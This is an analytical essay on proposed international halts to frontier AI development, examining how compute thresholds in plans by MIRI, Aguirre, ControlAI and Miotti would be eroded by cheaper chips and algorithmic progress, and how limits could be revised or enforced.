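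The conditions for ending the halt remain open to negotiation. Scher and colleagues suggest a long record of success in alignment research, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop more advanced AI. They would also let world leaders require progress on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.

Aguirre's prohibition would last until countries agreed to lift it. The agency proposed in Keep the Future Human could raise the caps if doing so became safe, for instance because developers could provide mathematical guarantees of safety.

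Before that agency existed, the decision would belong mainly to the United States. Aguirre's example begins with the American government asking companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would also cover foreign companies that do business in the United States or use chips made there. The government would urge other countries to take similar steps and could lift its own pause if they refused. This gives other countries a reason to cooperate, but one government's refusal could end the pause.

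In ControlAI's licensing scheme, the regulator's board could change the thresholds without an international agreement. The board could not license superintelligence or the banned capabilities, and if a legislature wrote those bans into law, only the legislature could remove them.

Miotti's treaty would have its members create an agency with the power to adjust or lift the moratorium. Any country could set stricter rules for itself. A country could also leave the treaty if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but it would have to explain those events and wait six months. The ban would still bind it during those months, and other governments could try to persuade it to stay or prepare for its departure. After that, the treaty would no longer stop the country from letting our company train a model of any size.

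## How faster chips and better algorithms change what a threshold allows

A threshold that suits one year's chips and training methods will not suit the next year's, even if every country stays in the agreement and obeys it. As manufacturers make faster chips, it takes fewer and cheaper devices to reach a fixed number of operations per second, so the limit becomes stricter and starts to cover small machines. Researchers also find better training methods, which make the limit more lenient because developers can use exempt machines to build more capable models with the same number of operations.

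### Faster chips

MIRI's limit would allow an owner 16 H100s but only seven of the newer B200s. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the computation a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. *Keep the Future Human* cites a study that similarly found the cost of a given performance fell by about 30 percent a year. If growth by a factor of 1.5 a year continued, the 16 H100-equivalents that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $100,000 after four years and about $30,000 after seven, roughly the price of one H100 in 2025.

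That cheaper cluster would run at the same speed, so it would still take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's training ban applies. But it would be smaller and draw less power, and Scher and colleagues expect more efficient chips to make data centres easier to conceal.

A fixed limit would eventually cover ordinary computers. MIRI estimates that most consumer PCs have between a tenth and a third of an H100's capacity. If PC performance at a given price grew 1.5-fold a year, one PC would exceed 16 H100-equivalents after about 10 to 13 years, well within a halt that might last decades. Aguirre says his own limits could also eventually apply to individual graphics chips. Governments could spare PC owners by raising the limit, but then an exempt cluster would reach 10^24 FLOP sooner. MIRI would slow this process by banning research into faster or more efficient AI chips and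 better ways to manufacture them.

### How quickly training methods improve

Researchers usually measure progress in training methods by how much less computation developers need each year to reach the same performance. They call this algorithmic progress, although it also includes better training data.

MIRI's draft uses a figure of three times a year, from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), an improvement of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3).

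The true uncertainty is probably larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Ho himself, uses updated data and gives an interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year for the same work. Ho also accepts the potentially serious criticism that the 2024 paper assumed all companies had equally good methods at any given time. That assumption is plainly false, and correcting it could make the estimated rate much higher or lower.

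Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about six times a year by a different method. They first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that:

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with more computation, and b is the quality of the training methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes from Meta's Llama series that were trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

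The weak point is k, because its estimate rests on only 12 models in three families. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold yearly improvement, and the Llama 3.1 models imply a 20-fold one. The full range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft. Scher took scores from an index of ten benchmarks and tracked the least training computation that had produced each score. Across models from 2023 to 2025, that amount fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and by a factor of about 60 in an average that gave more weight to the better-documented scores. As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The later one did better with about a tenth of the computation.

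In Scher's results, the computation needed fell by a factor of two a year at one score and by 30,000 at another. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who also worked on the estimate of six, told Scher that this made the method unreliable. He suspected that developers had tuned later models to do well on benchmarks, and pointed out that many of those models also use more computation when they answer. But he agreed that three times a year was too low. After considering other evidence, Scher's best guess is 20 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

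Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with a capability that someone else has already reached. This is the right measure if a dangerous model exists and a hidden group wants to build its own. Catching up is easier than going first, partly because developers can train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. If a halt worked, there would be no dangerous model to learn from, and a violator would have to develop one without that help. Ho points out that distillation makes existing capabilities easier to reproduce but doesn't let developers reach higher ones. A rate of 16 or 60 therefore probably overstates how quickly MIRI's threshold would become unsafe.

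Newer work has not much narrowed the range of estimates for algorithmic progress. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI review is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, supports the low end. The price of a given AI capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but the paper finds that the part due to better algorithms is close to the 2024 estimate for pre-training.

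### Four years of better methods

Small differences in the yearly rate become very large over a few years. The table shows the effect on MIRI's threshold after four years at three of the estimated rates. In two years, 16 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP. The third column shows how many FLOP the original methods would have needed to produce a model as good as one trained with 10^24 FLOP using the improved methods.

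| Yearly improvement | Improvement over four years | Two years on 16 H100s would equal | Limit that would keep the original protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 81 times | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.2 H100s |
| 6 times | About 1,300 times | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.01 H100s |
| 16 times | About 65,000 times | 6.6 × 10^28 FLOP | 0.0002 H100s |

If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a violator with 16 H100s could build a model comparable to one trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025, well below the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP used in that year's largest runs. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, the violator would exceed both those runs and the equivalent of Aguirre's 10^27 FLOP ban. If it grew sixteenfold, the same chips could match the largest runs of 2025 in about a week.

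Even at the lowest of these rates, governments would have to cut the limit to a fifth of an H100, the computing power of one or two ordinary PCs, to keep the original protection. Barnett thinks limits on computation would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

The higher thresholds would last only a little longer. After four years of threefold annual gains, ControlAI's licence would have to start at about one H100 and Aguirre's stronger verification at about 12. Plan A's estimate of the number of phones and PCs needed for a secret frontier run would fall in the same proportion.

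These figures assume that methods improve equally for small and large runs, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found much larger gains for large runs than for small ones. The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold improvement over a decade, but the gain for a run of 10^16 FLOP might have been only twentyfold in that time. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to larger runs.

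This is only modestly reassuring about MIRI's threshold, because 16 H100s can do far more than 10^16 FLOP. At 10^23 FLOP, which they reach in 73 days, the same research implies a gain of 2.23 times a year. Over four years, the gain would be 25 times instead of 81, and the limit would still have to fall below one H100.

A halt might also change which methods researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while training runs keep growing, so capabilities stall once computation stops increasing. But it adds that researchers facing a long-term shortage of computation might learn to keep getting more out of small runs, as university labs already do to some extent. Ho also observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training computation, and he thinks better data is the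 reason. A cap on computation would probably slow progress, but it would also give people a strong reason to improve the runs that remained legal.

### Could MIRI's threshold work without a research ban?

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make the chip limit last. By the estimate they use, steady algorithmic progress would shrink the largest safe cluster to a third of its size each year. Progress can also come in jumps that leave governments no time to react. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the gain at 10 to 50 times for large models. Someone might also succeed with a completely different approach to AI that needs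 far less hardware.

Their draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict new ways of training one model across several sites, because these would let owners combine clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring. The coalition's technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled, which governments would monitor, or banned, which nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish. Work on specific uses such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis would stay legal.

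Without these restrictions, governments could try lowering the chip limit as methods improved. A limit that started at 16 H100s would fall to a single H100 after two and a half years if methods became three times as efficient each year, or after one year if they became 16 times as efficient. Governments would then have to search for individual chips and, soon afterwards, PCs.

Another option is to leave the limit at 16 H100s and rely on the margin of safety. In two years, 16 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 used 500 times as much, and MIRI did not consider the models of that time dangerous in the relevant sense. Training methods would have to become 500 times more efficient before an exempt cluster could match those runs. That would take almost six years if efficiency tripled each year, three and a half if it grew sixfold, and a little over two if it grew 16-fold.

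A pause of two or three years might therefore work without a research ban, particularly if the training cap slowed research. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says many innovations look good in small experiments but not in large ones. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would outlaw the large experiments that show which ideas work. But MIRI wants a halt that can last for decades, and no fixed chip limit would remain effective that long if progress continued at anything like its recent rate.

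The ban would also have to be very effective. Suppose it slowed progress by 90 percent, so that 20 years brought as much improvement as two years do now. Exempt clusters would still become 9 times more useful if the original rate of improvement was threefold a year, and 256 times more useful if it was sixteenfold. Even in the slower case, governments would eventually have to lower the limit to about two H100s. The ban would let them lower the limit less often, but they would still have to keep lowering it.

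Enforcing the ban would require monitoring people as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an effort by a few people with ordinary hardware would be much harder to detect.

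These numbers may be too low if better data explains most of the recent progress, as Ho suspects. Companies that supply training data employ many people who would not call themselves AI researchers, and one of them, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025. MIRI's definition of frontier methods includes selecting and generating data. But a ban on improving data would be harder to define than a ban on new algorithms, because the same work produces better medical or legal tools, which the draft is meant to allow.

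The draft is also unclear about methods that improve an existing model without training it. The definition of frontier methods excludes prompting and other techniques that leave a model unchanged, yet the notes on the ban say the ban should cover algorithms for running models. People could therefore argue about whether it is legal to develop software that helps an old model work on a task for longer.

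There are precedents for restricting research, though none is a close match. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person works for a private company. Courts have never settled whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech. In 1975, biologists at the Asilomar conference agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA, but they did so voluntarily. MIRI's ban would affect a much larger industry, and many people in it don't believe their work is dangerous.

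### How quickly governments could revise the limits

Any of these thresholds would need regular changes, so the rules for revising them matter almost as much as the starting numbers. MIRI's draft has the fastest procedure, which lets the technical body's director-general make emergency changes to the size of a covered cluster, the training limits and the boundaries of restricted research. An emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

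Thirty days is quick enough to keep up with steady progress. Algorithms that improve threefold a year get about 9 percent better in that time, and those that improve 16-fold a year get 26 percent better. But if the United States or China vetoes the emergency change, the limit returns to the old, higher number on the thirty-first day. A year of deadlock would leave it at least three times too high, and the draft does not say whether the director-general could issue the same change again. A safer rule would keep the lower limit in force until the council voted to raise it, though governments might be reluctant to give one official that much power.

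*Keep the Future Human* describes its caps of 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s as starting points, "adjustable as appropriate", but Chapter 8 gives no timetable for reviewing them and no test for when they should change. Aguirre expects the caps to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper. He thinks a computation limit would not be useful for very long if training at the most advanced level became 2.5 times more efficient each year, as image recognition once did. He would then rely on rules based on a system's risks or capabilities. His plan already includes some of these rules, so it would be weakened less than MIRI's if computation stopped being a good guide.

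The closest thing *A Narrow Path* has to a revision rule is the power of ControlAI's proposed national regulator to change its own thresholds. Unless other countries copied each change, their developers would have looser limits. If the members of Miotti's treaty reviewed its thresholds once a year, by each meeting the limits would allow models equivalent to those that a run three times the limit would have produced a year earlier, or 16 times the limit at the faster rate.

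In all these plans, faster chips would put pressure on officials to raise the limit, while better algorithms would put pressure on them to lower it. If governments cut MIRI's cluster limit to a third each year while PCs became 1.5 times as fast, an ordinary PC would reach the limit after about three years. PC owners would then have good reason to demand a higher limit, just when officials concerned about safety wanted a lower one.

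### Is FLOP/s the right measure?

All the hardware thresholds in these plans use operations per second, which leaves out memory and how well the chips in a cluster work together. Two clusters that perform the same number of operations per second can therefore differ in how quickly they train a model, or in whether a large model fits on them. Scher and colleagues say these features matter less than processing speed.

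For enforcing a training cap, the reply is mostly right. A cluster cannot perform more operations than its peak speed allows, so slow memory or poor networking can only make a run take longer. MIRI's calculation already assumes that a violator achieves 50 percent of peak speed. Even a perfect system would only double that, cutting the time 16 H100s need to reach 10^24 FLOP from two years to one. Training methods that become three times as efficient each year have the same effect in about eight months.

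The measure treats some harmless machines as dangerous. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a cluster with slow cables may be almost useless for training and still exceed the limit. MIRI's draft addresses this inside monitored facilities, where the technical body could limit the chips' connections, speed or memory bandwidth to separate permitted use of existing models from prohibited training.

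The objection is stronger when the concern is someone running a dangerous model that already exists. A manufacturer could design a chip with modest speed and a lot of fast memory. It would run large models well but have a low score. The memory limit that MIRI added in April 2026 closes part of this gap. Under the original definition, an owner could keep 16 chips with an H100's speed and twice its memory, but nine of them would exceed the new limit of 1,280 GB.
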